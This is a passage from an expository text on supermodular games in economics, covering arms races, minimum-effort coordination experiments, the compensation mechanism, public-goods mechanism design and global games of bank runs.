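Each term of the payoff meets the conditions. A larger rival stock makes an extra weapon more valuable because B is concave, so the two countries' stocks are complements. The cross-derivative of −C(Iₙ(t)) with respect to xₙ(t) and xₙ(t − 1) is (1 − δ)C″, which is at least zero because C is convex, so a country's own stocks in successive periods are also complements. Stocks in other pairs of periods do not interact. Milgrom and Roberts cite a result of Arthur Veinott to show that the infinite sum of these terms has the same properties. They also limit how much a country can build in a period and verify that the feasible paths still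 form a complete lattice.

In the symmetric equilibrium, both countries build at the rate I* for which

C′(I*) = B′(0)/[1 − β(1 − δ)].

The right side is the value of an extra weapon over its lifetime. For example, if B′(0) = 10, β = 0.8 and δ = 0.25, an extra weapon is worth 10 in the first period, 6 in the second, 3.6 in the third and so on, for a total of 25. If building I weapons costs I²/2, each country builds 25 per period and its stock approaches 100, but neither country gets ahead. Since only one rate satisfies the equation, the game is dominance-solvable, even though each strategy is an infinite list of numbers.

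This result depends on the countries' commitment. If they could observe each other's stocks and respond, each would need a plan for every history of the race, including histories that its own choices rule out. Echenique's conditions would then hold only with the same kind of exact indifference as in the two-stage games.

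## The minimum-effort experiments: stable equilibria that leave everyone worse off

Unlike the arms race, many supermodular games have several equilibria, and we need experiments to find out where people end up between the smallest and the largest. In the best-known experiment of this kind, which van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) describe in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, that range includes every choice available to the players.

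Groups of 14 to 16 students played for ten rounds. In each round, everyone chose an effort, a whole number from 1 to 7, without communicating. The experimenters then announced the lowest effort in the group. Each player earned, in dollars,

0.2 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.1 × (own effort) + 0.6.

The payoffs describe a team whose output depends on the effort of its least hard-working member. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) traces the game to Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but can each hunt rabbits alone.

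Let m be the lowest effort among the other players. If a player raises their effort from e to e + 1, the group's minimum rises by 1 when m is above e, and the player's payoff rises by 0.1. Otherwise the minimum stays the same and the payoff falls by 0.1. The change in payoff never gets smaller when others raise their effort, so payoffs have increasing differences and the game is supermodular.

A player's best response is always to choose m, the lowest effort among the other players. If everyone chooses the same effort, a player who deviates loses 10 cents for each unit above or below it. Each of the seven common choices is therefore a *strict* equilibrium, meaning that any deviation makes the player worse off. There are no other pure equilibria, because anyone above the minimum would gain by lowering their effort. These equilibria are Pareto-ranked, from $0.70 each when everyone chooses 1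 to $1.30 each when everyone chooses 7. Iterated elimination removes no effort levels, so the theorem on adaptive dynamics implies only that play stays between 1 and 7.

### From five to one in ten rounds

The table shows how many people chose each effort level in the seven groups combined (Wang 2025, *Coordination*). The groups had 107 people in total, but the first-round figures leave one out.

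| Effort | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 33 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 10 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 34 | 24 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 17 | 23 | 24 | 15 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 18 | 25 | 17 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 13 | 17 | 31 | 17 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 37 | 77 |

The average effort fell from 5.2 to 1.7. By the last round, 72% of the players chose 1, which earned them $0.70 each when they could all have earned $1.30 each.

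The first-round choices were too high for groups of this size. Raising effort from e to e + 1 is worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else chooses at least e + 1 is above one half. Suppose each of a player's 14 partners chooses like a random person in the first column. The chance that all 14 choose at least 2 is about 77%, but the chance that they all choose at least 3 is only 38%, so the player's best choice is 2. With a single partner drawn from the same column, the best choice would be 5.

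Best-response dynamics account for only part of the fall. If three or more players each choose the best response to the previous round's efforts, they settle on the lowest first-round effort within two rounds. In five of the seven groups, that effort was 2, 3 or 4. But by the fifth round, the minimum was 1 in every group. Some players must have gone below the previous minimum, perhaps because they expected others to do so.

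Van Huyck and colleagues also had groups play with no cost of effort, so everyone earned 0.2 times the minimum plus 0.6. Crawford reports that 84% of subjects chose 7 immediately and 96% by the fifth round. The theory gives the same bounds as before. Everyone choosing 1 is still an equilibrium, because all efforts pay the same when everyone else chooses 1, but it is no longer strict. Every effort below 7 is now weakly dominated.

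When the experimenters restored the cost of effort, effort collapsed again, and 84% of the subjects reached 1 within five rounds. The period of free effort had no lasting effect, unlike the temporary bonus for the two partners, even though *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) reports that efficient precedents had emerged in four sessions.

Pairs that stayed together, playing with the original payoffs, behaved differently. In the first round, 9 of the 24 players chose 7 and 8 chose 1, but by the seventh round 21 chose 7. Wang notes that players who began at 7 would wait a couple of rounds for their partners to follow. Against a partner who chooses 1, a player loses 60 cents per round by choosing 7 instead of 1, but earns 60 cents more per round once the partner follows. One round of success therefore makes up for one round of waiting. In a group of 15, waiting is profitable only if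 all 14 others follow.

Adaptive dynamics exclude giving up payoff now to influence a partner's later choices, and doing so makes little sense when partners change every round. When the experimenters reshuffled the pairs each round, subjects' effort showed no clear trend. In the last rounds, the most common effort was 7 and the median was 5.

### Rules for choosing an equilibrium

Game theorists have proposed several rules for predicting which of many equilibria people will play. *Payoff dominance*, to which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave priority in their general theory of equilibrium selection, picks an equilibrium that is better for everyone than any other. In these experiments, that is always the equilibrium in which everyone chooses 7. *Security* picks the action whose worst possible payoff is highest. An effort of 1 guarantees $0.70 while an effort of 7 guarantees only $0.10,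 so security picks 1 whatever the size of the group. Without a cost of effort, every choice guarantees $0.80, so security makes no prediction.

Payoff dominance predicts first choices better than final ones. According to *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997), it matched 31% of first choices in the large groups and 37% in the reshuffled pairs. Only 2% of first choices in the large groups were 1, the choice security predicts. *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking* (Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri, 2009) also finds that payoff dominance fits first choices better than security does. By the last round, security fit the large groups' choices better. But it fails for the fixed pairs, who had the same payoffs and moved to 7.

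Crawford's evolutionary account from 1991 explains why group size matters. It uses John Maynard Smith's *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which earns strictly more than any alternative that a small part of a large population might adopt. Suppose everyone in a group chooses 7 and one player drops to 6. That player's payoff falls from $1.30 to $1.20, so the move is a mistake by the Nash equilibrium standard. But everyone still at 7 now earns $1.10, less than the player who dropped. If more successful choices spread, players move towards 6, even though the first player to choose it lost money.

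In a population that meets in random pairs, a player who drops to 6 hurts only one partner. The others still earn $1.30 at 7, so 6 does not spread. All seven common efforts are therefore evolutionarily stable, whereas only 1 is stable in a large group that plays together. This matches the experimental contrast between the large groups and the reshuffled pairs. Crawford does not take the biology literally, since people can understand their incentives and learn from what others do. Group size matters because, in a large group, a small chance of low effort by each player adds up to a large chance of a low minimum.

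Best responses have the same asymmetry. If one of 15 players slips from 7 to 6 and all then respond at once, the other 14 drop to 6 and that player returns to 7. In the next round, that player drops to 6 too, and the group stays there. If everyone is at 6 and one player moves up to 7, the others stay at 6 and that player comes back down. One player can therefore lower the group's choice but not raise it, and further slips are possible until everyone chooses 1, the lowest option.

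Crawford later modeled this as a learning process. Each player moves from their own last effort towards the last announced minimum, plus a random term that represents their own expectations about what others will do. The random terms shrink as players learn to predict each other, so play eventually settles. Until then, the lowest term in the group lowers the minimum, more so in larger groups. For example, if each player independently has a 10% chance of going one step below the last minimum, the chance that at least one does so is 79% in a group of 15 and 19% in a pair.

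If pay depends on the group's median effort instead of its minimum, high and low errors tend to cancel out, so effort should not drift downward. Van Huyck and colleagues tested this version in groups of nine, with a penalty that grew with the square of a player's distance from the median. Any effort level chosen by everyone is again a strict equilibrium. Each group converged to its first-round median, which was usually below the efficient level, but effort did not fall further.

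### The maximiser of the potential

Another rule uses a *potential*, a function that, like P in the section on quantities, changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any player who alone changes their action. In a minimum-effort game with n players, let player i's payoff be

a × min(e₁, …, eₙ) − b × eᵢ,

with a > b ≥ 0. A constant such as the 0.6 makes no difference. The potential is

V = a × min(e₁, …, eₙ) − b × (e₁ + … + eₙ).

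When player i alone changes effort, the first term changes as it does in the player's payoff. In the second term, only beᵢ changes, so V and the payoff change by the same amount. If effort is costly, V can be highest only when all efforts are equal, because any effort above the minimum adds cost and nothing else. At a common effort e,

V = ae − nbe = (a − nb)e.

So V is highest at the highest effort if nb < a, and at the lowest effort if nb > a. Here a is one player's benefit from raising the minimum by one unit, and nb is the total cost to all players. The equilibrium conditions do not include n because each player weighs a against only their own cost, b.

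With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, nb is between 1.4 and 1.6 in the large groups, far above a. If effort is free, nb is 0. For pairs, nb equals a, so the potential is the same at every common effort level.

| Version of the game | Payoff dominance | Security | Highest potential | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large groups | 7 | 1 | 1 | 72% choose 1 |
| Large groups, free effort | 7 | no prediction | 7 | 96% choose 7 |
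| Reshuffled pairs | 7 | 1 | no prediction | no clear trend |
| Fixed pairs | 7 | 1 | no prediction | 21 of 24 choose 7 |

Potential is the only one of these rules that the data never contradict, but it gives no prediction in half the cases. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, point out that the other two cases are extreme, with nb/a at either 0 or about 7 compared with the threshold of 1. Many other rules based on group size and costs would have given the same predictions.

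### Changing the cost of effort

Goeree and Holt therefore tested both sides of the threshold with small groups. In each of six sessions, ten students played ten rounds in reshuffled pairs. They could choose any effort from 110 to 170, including fractions, and each earned, in cents, the lower of the pair's two efforts minus b times their own. The cost b was 1/4 in three sessions and 3/4 in the other three. At either cost, the best response is to match the partner's effort, so every common effort is an equilibrium and best-response dynamics are the same. The extremal equilibria are 110 and 170 in both cases, and the comparative statics theorem implies only that they do not rise as b increases. The potential is highest at 170 when b is 1/4 and at 110 when b is 3/4.

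Effort started near the middle of the range in every session, and by the fifth round it differed clearly between the two treatments. The table gives average efforts in the last three rounds.

| Cost of effort | First session | Second session | Third session | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 151 | 166 | 159 | 159 |
| 3/4 | 131 | 112 | 135 | 126 |

If cost made no difference, all three low-cost sessions would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking above all three high-cost sessions. Higher costs also hurt players by worsening coordination. With a cost of 3/4, each player in a pair earns 42.5 cents if both choose 170 and 27.5 cents if both choose 110, so both would still prefer the highest effort.

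Average efforts did not reach either end, however. Goeree and Holt explain this with *stochastic potential*, which adds a reward for randomness to the expected potential. The reward has a weight μ that represents the size of players' errors. They and Simon Anderson had shown that maximising it leads to a *logit equilibrium*, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. Let f(e) be the density of efforts and F(e) the share below e. For two players with a = 1, the condition is

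μf′(e) = f(e)[1 − F(e) − b].

The term in brackets is the expected gain from slightly more effort, which raises the minimum with probability 1 − F(e) and always costs b. Where this gain is positive, the density rises with effort. With b = 1/4, the density rises until three quarters of efforts lie below e, so most efforts are high. With b = 3/4, it starts to fall once a quarter of efforts lie below e. As errors vanish, the distribution concentrates at the maximiser of the ordinary potential.

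Goeree and Holt estimated μ from the two-person data and obtained predicted averages of 154 and 126. Since they chose μ to fit these data, groups of three provided a stronger test, with one session at each of two costs. With b = 1/2, nb is 1.5, and effort was close to the predicted 129. With b = 1/10, nb is 0.3, and effort rose as predicted, but it passed the predicted 154 and stayed at the upper limit of 170. Adding a third player therefore does not by itself cause coordination to fail, and a group of three can do better than a pair if the cost of effort is low enough.

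The model misses some effects of history. In the high-cost session that ended at 112, subjects started with unusually low efforts, which may have made them more pessimistic. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2008) raise a broader objection in *Limiting LQRE as a Model of Limiting Outcomes*, which examines the logit equilibrium as errors vanish. In the minimum-effort game, this limit coincides with the maximiser of the potential. In the median game with continuous efforts, everyone should choose the highest effort in this limit, but three of the six groups settled on 4 and the other three almost entirely on 5. With seven whole-number efforts, the prediction becomes 4, so it depends on how finely players can vary their effort.

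The model predicts the highest effort even when pay depends on the group's minimum, provided that efforts are continuous and the penalty is the squared one from the median game. In a related experiment, groups of five and seven chose among about 100 effort levels, and in some groups pay depended on the second-lowest effort. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that efforts rose over 21 rounds but stopped well short of the top. The potential therefore predicts whether costs and group size raise or lower effort in minimum games, but it does not reliably predict where groups stop.

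### Is coordination failure common?

Colin Camerer concluded in a 2003 book that coordination failure is the rule. Devetag and Ortmann argue in their survey that it is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. They do not dispute the original results, which several teams have replicated with groups of 6 to 14. They base their argument on the many ways experimenters have since restored high effort.

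Some of these change the incentives. High effort becomes more common if the best equilibrium pays more or if overshooting the minimum costs less. Playing more rounds with smaller stakes in each also helps, because players risk less by experimenting. However, Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart found that it did not bring groups all the way to the efficient outcome. Showing players everyone's choices tends to help small groups, but it sped up the decline in the large groups of the original experiment.

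Other interventions do not change the incentives. Andreas Blume and Ortmann let players announce their intended effort before each choice. The announcements were free and not binding, but groups quickly converged to the efficient equilibrium. In the median game, van Huyck and colleagues auctioned nine places among 18 people before every round. A price already paid does not change best responses. But in all eight groups, bidding drove the price so high that players could recover it only if everyone chose 7, and within five rounds everyone did. Without auctions, all six groups had ended in inefficient equilibria. The auction selects optimists, but Crawford argues that this alone cannot explain the complete success. Players may also have inferred from the price that the others intended to choose 7.

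Roberto Weber built large groups gradually, starting with small ones that had learned to coordinate and adding people who knew the group's history. Some of these groups kept their high efforts as they grew. A group that grows slowly and one that starts at full size can therefore play the same game and end up in different equilibria, which limits how well any rule based on payoffs alone, including maximizing the potential, can predict the equilibrium a group reaches.

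The survey shows more convincingly that coordination failure can be avoided than that it is rare. Experimenters chose these devices because they expected them to help, so the number of successes does not show how often groups fail without them. Devetag and Ortmann argue that people outside the laboratory can usually talk, watch one another and build on past success. But they concede that the literature cannot settle how common failure is, partly because experimenters have rarely matched group sizes and payoffs to those of real organisations.

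## An experiment on taxes and subsidies: does complementarity help people reach equilibrium?

The minimum-effort games had many equilibria, so the theorem on adaptive dynamics did not determine their outcome. When a supermodular game has only one equilibrium, the theorem implies that adaptive players will reach it. It does not establish how long they will take, or whether they would do worse in a game that is not quite supermodular. Chen and Gazzale studied both questions in the laboratory, using a game with an adjustable penalty. Changing the penalty alters how players respond to each other but does not move the intended equilibrium.

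### The compensation mechanism

Suppose a factory pollutes a fishery. Producing x units earns the factory 24x − x²/80 and costs the fishery x²/40. Left alone, the factory would produce 960 units, but joint profit is highest at 320. A tax of 16 per unit would make the factory choose 320, but a regulator who doesn't know the harm cannot work out the right tax. Hal Varian's *compensation mechanism*, from 1994, relies on the two firms to find it. The factory announces p₁, the compensation the fishery will receive per unit, while the fishery announces p₂, the tax the factory will pay per unit. Both see the two prices, and the factory then decides how much to produce. Each firm also pays a penalty if the prices differ, so their profits are

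factory: 24x − x²/80 − p₂x − α(p₁ − p₂)²

fishery: p₁x − x²/40 − β(p₁ − p₂)².

Varian's version has no penalty for the fishery (β = 0). John Cheng added one in 1998.

Folding back from the last stage, the factory produces 960 − 40p₂ units. Its own price affects only its penalty, so its best response is to match p₂. The fishery's best response is

p₂ = [(β − 20)p₁ + 960] / (β + 40).

Higher compensation makes the fishery want more production, which it can encourage with a lower tax. The penalty has the opposite effect because it gives the fishery a reason to keep p₂ close to p₁. The two effects cancel at β = 20, where the fishery's best response is p₂ = 16 for any p₁. The best response slopes down when β is below 20 and up when it is above 20, so the game is supermodular exactly when β is at least 20. At every β, the best response to p₁ = 16 is p₂ = 16.

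The table shows what happens if both firms start at 20 and then always respond to each other's last price.

| Round | Factory, β = 0 | Fishery, β = 0 | Factory, β = 40 | Fishery, β = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 17 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| 3 | 14 | 17 | 17 | 16.25 |
| 4 | 17 | 17 | 16.25 | 16.25 |
| 5 | 17 | 15.5 | 16.25 | 16.06 |

Prices overshoot 16 when β is 0 and approach it from one side when β is 40, but they converge in both cases. Supermodularity is sufficient for convergence, not necessary. (Reversing the order on one firm's prices would not make the game with β = 0 supermodular, because the factory wants to follow the fishery while the fishery wants to do the opposite of the factory.)

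Production in the laboratory could not fall below 0 or rise above 500, and these limits create equilibria besides the one at 16. Chen and Gazzale describe that equilibrium as unique, which follows from their first-order conditions if the limits are ignored. When β is 20 and both firms announce 40, the factory produces nothing and the fishery earns 0. If the fishery cut the tax to 16, it would receive 12,800 in compensation, suffer 2,560 in harm and pay a penalty of 11,520, so it would lose 1,280. No other tax would earn it more than 0, so both firms stay at 40. When β is 20, every common price from 0 to 3 and from 38 to 40 is an equilibrium. When β is 40, the ranges grow to 0 to 7 and 31 to 40. When β is 0, 16 is the only equilibrium.

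The extremal equilibria of the supermodular versions are therefore the lowest and highest possible prices, so the theorem's bounds don't rule out any price. The theorem still implies convergence to 16 once prices stay between 8 and 30. Nearly half of the players started at 20, so the extra equilibria probably mattered little.

### What people did

Chen and Gazzale recruited 324 students for 27 sessions of 12 people. In each session, six people played the factory and six played the fishery for all 60 rounds. Prices were whole numbers from 0 to 40. Everyone knew both payoff functions, and the computer matched people with a random partner each round. Rematching discouraged pairs from colluding on high compensation and a low tax, which would have benefited both players at the experimenters' expense.

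The table covers the last 20 rounds. A price counts as near equilibrium if it is 15, 16 or 17. Efficiency is joint profit from production as a share of the maximum, leaving out taxes and penalties. Efficiency would have been 68% without the mechanism.

| α | β | Slope of fishery's best response | Factory near equilibrium | Fishery near equilibrium | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −0.5 | 20% | 20% | 73.3% |
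| 20 | 0 | −0.5 | 30% | 30% | 82.5% |
| 20 | 18 | −0.03 | 46% | 61% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 37% | 60% | 92.9% |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 48% | 58% | 90.3% |
| 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 44% | 65% | 95.7% |

Players converged to equilibrium much better with β at 18 or 20 than at 0. With α at 20, raising β from 0 to 20 increased the share of players who chose exactly 16 from 5% to 25% for factories and from 6% to 28% for fisheries. Players converged about as well with β at 18 as at 20, even though the game is not supermodular at 18, so crossing the threshold for supermodularity made little difference. Raising β to 40 did not significantly improve convergence, although efficiency may have risen slightly.

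Results varied a lot between sessions. With α and β both at 20, the share of fishery prices near equilibrium was 23% in one session and 90% in another. With only four or five sessions per treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between 18, 20 and 40. The evidence for a difference between 0 and the other values is much stronger.

Learning speed followed a similar pattern. Players improved quickly at first and more slowly later, and fisheries improved significantly faster when β was 18 or more. Fisheries with β = 18 started a little more slowly than those with β = 20 or 40, then caught up. For factories, the estimated difference between β = 0 and β = 20 had the same sign but was only about one and a half times its standard error.

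A drawback of a high penalty is a larger budget surplus. Away from equilibrium, the taxes and penalties the mechanism collects need not equal the compensation it pays out. It ran a surplus in 22 of the 27 sessions, and the surplus was significantly larger at β = 40 than at 18 or 20.

### Slopes and incentives

Raising β changes the slope of the fishery's best response and also increases the loss from a mistake. A fishery that misses its best response by one unit loses 40 + β points, which is 40 points at β = 0, 58 at β = 18, 60 at β = 20 and 80 at β = 40. People might therefore choose better at higher β simply because they have more to lose.

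The evidence suggests this is at most part of the explanation. Raising β from 20 to 40 increased the cost of a mistake by a third but had little effect on convergence. The other penalty, α, provides a cleaner test because it changes the factory's cost of a mistake without changing any slopes. Doubling α had inconsistent effects. With β at 20, factories chose exactly 16 25% of the time instead of 13%, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. With β at 0, more fisheries came near equilibrium, but not significantly more factories did. The stakes were small in any case. With both penalties at 20, missing by one unit cost a factory half a cent and a fishery 1.4 cents.

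Chen and Gazzale also considered whether the penalty simply draws attention to matching. Matching alone would not take players from 20 to 16, and a model in which fisheries respond to the price they expect predicted their choices better than one in which they try to match that price. Fisheries did match more often when β was higher, but the lower cost of matching accounts for this.

A harder problem is that the experiment does not separate the sign of the slope from its size. When β is 18, the fishery's best price lies between 15.2 and 16.4 for almost any price the factory might choose, so the fishery hardly needs to predict the factory's price. At β = 20 it doesn't need to predict it at all, as long as the factory avoids extreme prices. Even at β = 40 the slope is only half as steep as at β = 0. So people may learn more easily because best responses rise, or just because they are nearly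 flat. A treatment with β = 8 would have helped, because its slope of −0.25 is the same size as the slope at β = 40 but has the opposite sign.

### Would they get there eventually?

Prices were still converging after 60 rounds in several treatments, so Chen and Gazzale used simulations to extend the experiment. They fitted three learning models to two sessions from each treatment and tested them on the rest. In stochastic fictitious play, players usually but not always choose a best response to a weighted average of past prices. In functional experience-weighted attraction, players also track what each price has earned or would have earned. In the payoff assessment model, players track only how much they have earned from the prices they tried and similar ones.

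All three models predicted behaviour only slightly better than random choice. Their error scores in individual sessions were between about 0.87 and 0.98, compared with 0.98 for random choice and between 1.4 and 2.0 for the assumption that everyone always plays the equilibrium. The payoff assessment model did slightly better than the other two.

In the simulations, with α at 20, 57% of fisheries were near equilibrium by round 500 when β was 0, compared with 87%, 83% and 93% when β was 18, 20 and 40. The disadvantage of β = 0 therefore persisted, even though best responses converge in that game too. With α at 10 and β at 0, only 23% of fisheries got near equilibrium, so a higher penalty on the factory (α) partly made up for a low penalty on the fishery (β). These figures depend on simulated people continuing to learn roughly as real people did in the last 15 rounds.

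### Penalties in public-goods mechanisms

The results matter for anyone designing an institution that people will use repeatedly. An institution with an efficient equilibrium is of little use if people never reach it. Economists had already met this problem with *public goods*, such as clean air, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they pay. Theodore Groves and John Ledyard proposed a mechanism in 1977 in which each of n people proposes an addition xᵢ to the total, X. If a unit of the good costs q, person i pays

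qX/n + (γ/2)[((n − 1)/n)(xᵢ − mᵢ)² − vᵢ],

where mᵢ is the average of the others' proposals and vᵢ is their variance. People share the cost equally, but those who stray from the others' average pay more. The variance term makes the payments add up to exactly the cost of the good, and person i cannot affect it.

In *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, Chen and Plott (1996) tested the mechanism with groups of five students and penalties (γ) of 1 and 100. Each group played 25 paid rounds with one penalty and about as many with the other. The efficient total was 5 under both penalties. In equilibrium, the five proposals are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 under the low penalty, and all five are 1 under the high penalty.

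| | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium proposals | 38% | 80% |
| Best responses to the previous round | 40% | 80% |
| Rounds with the efficient total | 28% | 47% |
| Efficiency | 91.1% | 97.7% |

The cross-derivative of person i's payoff is γ/5 minus the rate at which that person's marginal value for the good falls as the total grows. The highest rate in the experiment was 3.6, so the game is supermodular when γ is at least 18. With γ = 1, four of the five best responses slope downward. If everyone simultaneously best-responded to the previous round, deviations from equilibrium could change sign and grow by over 40% each round, much as they did for the four firms choosing quantities. With γ = 100, all five best responses slope upward, and deviations shrink by about a tenth each round.

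But steeper incentives are a much more serious rival explanation here. A one-unit mistake reduced a player's payoff by between 0.4 and 2.2 points under the low penalty and by at least 40 under the high one. This probably mattered, because in one role the best response had a slope of 0.25 under both penalties, yet the share of equilibrium choices rose from 39% to 71%. Under the low penalty, the equilibrium proposal of −1 often earned the same payoff as −2 after rounding, and half of the people in this role mostly chose −2. People in this role may also have found it easier to respond well under the high penalty because the other four players' choices were steadier.

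In *Learning and Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Public Goods Provision*, Chen and Tang (1998) ran a larger test with seven independent groups per version and 100 rounds. The high penalty again did far better than the low one. Both did better than a mechanism by Mark Walker that has equally attractive equilibria in theory but is not supermodular.

### Later tests

Chen (2002), in *A family of supermodular Nash mechanisms implementing Lindahl allocations*, reports that in experiments on public-goods mechanisms designed to give people the right incentives, games converged exactly when they were supermodular. This is encouraging, but the games also differed in other ways, including how much players lost by making mistakes.

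*Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy, 2005) compared five mechanisms in the same setting. People behaved roughly as if they were responding to the average of the last few rounds. Play came close to equilibrium under the Groves-Ledyard mechanism but did not reliably converge under Walker's mechanism or a proportional tax. Walker's mechanism often left people with less than they had started with. Voluntary contributions also converged, even though they are strategic substitutes (an extra unit of the good is worth less when others give more), but the equilibrium was inefficient.

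Healy also gives conditions under which responses to recent averages converge without supermodularity. When best responses are linear, they converge if players do not react too strongly to one another in either direction. Setting aside the limits on production, the game between the factory and the fishery meets this condition at every β, so in theory play converges even at β = 0. The students did poorly there, which shows that convergence in theory can be too slow or too fragile to help within 60 rounds.

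Chen's own mechanism is supermodular by design. Each person proposes an addition to the public good and estimates the total, and pays a penalty for a wrong estimate. Two parameters control the penalties and prices, and the game is supermodular when both lie in a certain range. Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012) compared it with Walker's mechanism and one by Taesung Kim. Chen's mechanism came closest to equilibrium and converged fastest. But while people were still learning, it produced budget surpluses and deficits that typically outweighed the gains from providing the good. Kim's mechanism also came fairly close to equilibrium and wasted much less during learning.

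### Adding complementarity on purpose

Mathevet (2010), in *Supermodular mechanism design*, asks when a designer can make an existing mechanism supermodular. Suppose two people report their tastes for a public good, θ₁ and θ₂, which are private and spread evenly from 0 to 1. A level x of the good is worth θ₁x − x² to person 1 and θ₂x + x²/2 to person 2, so the best level is θ₁ + θ₂. A standard payment scheme makes honesty an equilibrium, but people would not easily find it. If person 2 exaggerates by 0.1 on average, person 1 wants to understate by 0.2. Person 2 then wants to understate by 0.2 as well, person 1 responds by exaggerating by 0.4, and their biases keep changing direction.

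Mathevet's solution is to add a term to each person's payment,

ρᵢ × (own report) × (other's report − other's average taste).

This term rewards a high report when the other person also reports above average. If the other person is honest, the term is zero on average whatever one reports, so honesty remains an equilibrium. If person 2 biases their report by b, person 1 now wants to bias theirs by (ρ₁ − 2)b, and if person 1 biases their report by b, person 2 wants to bias theirs by (ρ₂ + 1)b. The game is supermodular when neither multiplier is negative.

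| ρ₁ | ρ₂ | Multipliers | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 and 1 | honesty, but biases cycle |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | honesty only, stable |
| 3.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 and 1.5 | honesty is unstable; in the lowest equilibrium people understate by up to 0.47 and 0.55 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 and 2 | honesty is unstable; both can always report 0, or always report 1 |

Too much complementarity therefore creates new equilibria and makes the intended one unstable. Mathevet proves that stronger complementarity can only widen the range between the extremal equilibria, so the designer should add as little as possible. In this example the minimum is ρ₁ = 2 and ρ₂ = −1, which makes both multipliers zero. Each person's best report then doesn't depend on the other's bias, just as the fishery's best price didn't depend on the factory's at β = 20. Mathevet cites Chen and Gazzale as evidence that supermodular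 games converge strikingly better. Their results fit his advice to add the minimum better than they fit this claim, since the game at β = 18, just below the threshold, converged as well as the supermodular games.

The method works for any mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium, provided that payoffs are suitably continuous and the original substitutability is bounded, so that a large enough ρ can offset it. Taneva and Mathevet's *Finite Supermodular Design with Interdependent Valuations* extends the method to cases where one person's information affects the outcome's value to others.

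The extra payments add risk by making each person's income depend more on what others report. They can also unbalance the budget. With two people, the payments cancel out only if ρ₁ and ρ₂ add up to zero, but supermodularity requires them to add up to at least 1. With three or more people, Mathevet shows that a designer can balance the budget if the decision is efficient, but this may require more complementarity than the minimum. In one three-person example, balanced payments move the extremal equilibria to the lowest and highest possible reports, while the minimal payments keep every equilibrium close to honest reporting.

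The main result doesn't cover auctions, because a tiny change in one bid can change who wins, and no finite ρ can offset such a jump. Mathevet gets around this by giving the highest bidder a high probability of winning instead of a guarantee. As that probability approaches certainty, the payments must add more complementarity, and eventually honesty is no longer the only equilibrium.

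## Bank runs and private information: which equilibrium survives small doubts

Adding complementarity could create unwanted equilibria in Mathevet's mechanisms, but private information can remove them. Suppose many small depositors each decide whether to leave their money in a bank. Withdrawing pays 0, and staying pays θ − w, where θ measures how sound the bank's investments are and w is the share of depositors who withdraw. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, analyse the same payoffs as an investment problem and note that a simplified model of bank runs reduces to them.

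The game is supermodular if staying counts as the higher action, because a depositor gains more from staying when others stay. When everyone knows θ, depositors stay whatever the others do if θ is above 1, and withdraw whatever the others do if θ is below 0. If θ is between 0 and 1, "all stay" and "all withdraw" are both equilibria, so iterated elimination removes neither action. At θ = 0.9, for example, each depositor would earn 0.9 if all stayed, but nobody gains by staying alone during a run.

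### Elimination from both ends

Now suppose that each depositor sees only a signal x, which equals θ plus a private error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Before seeing their signals, depositors consider every value of θ equally likely, so for a depositor with signal x, the expected value of θ is x. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced games of this type in 1993 and called them *global games*.

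Let σ be 0.25. A depositor with a signal below 0 withdraws, because staying has a negative expected payoff even if everyone else stays. A depositor with a signal of 0.1 might stay if nobody else withdrew. But the difference between two depositors' errors has standard deviation √2σ, or about 0.35, so this depositor expects 39% of the others to have signals below 0 and therefore to withdraw. Staying then has an expected payoff of at most 0.1 − 0.39 = −0.29, so the depositor withdraws too. The same reasoning applies to every signal up to about 0.245, where the expected share of signals below 0 equals the signal.

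More generally, if everyone with a signal below k withdraws, a depositor with signal x expects at least a share Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)) to withdraw, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The next cutoff is the x that solves

x = Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)).

Elimination also works from the top. Depositors with signals above 1 stay, which makes staying worthwhile for those slightly below 1, and so on.

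| Round | Withdraw if the signal is below | Stay if the signal is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 3 | 0.366 | 0.634 |
| 4 | 0.429 | 0.571 |
| 5 | 0.462 | 0.538 |

Both cutoffs converge to 1/2, the only value at which x = k solves the equation. The game is therefore dominance-solvable, and depositors stay if their signal is above 1/2 and withdraw if it is below. Smaller errors slow the elimination but do not change its limit. With σ = 0.1, the cutoffs after five rounds are still 0.36 and 0.64.

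As with the two firms' prices, increasing differences let us check only two extreme cases in each round: either all depositors whose choice is still open stay, or all of them withdraw. A strategy now assigns an action to every signal, and it ranks higher if the depositor stays at more signals.

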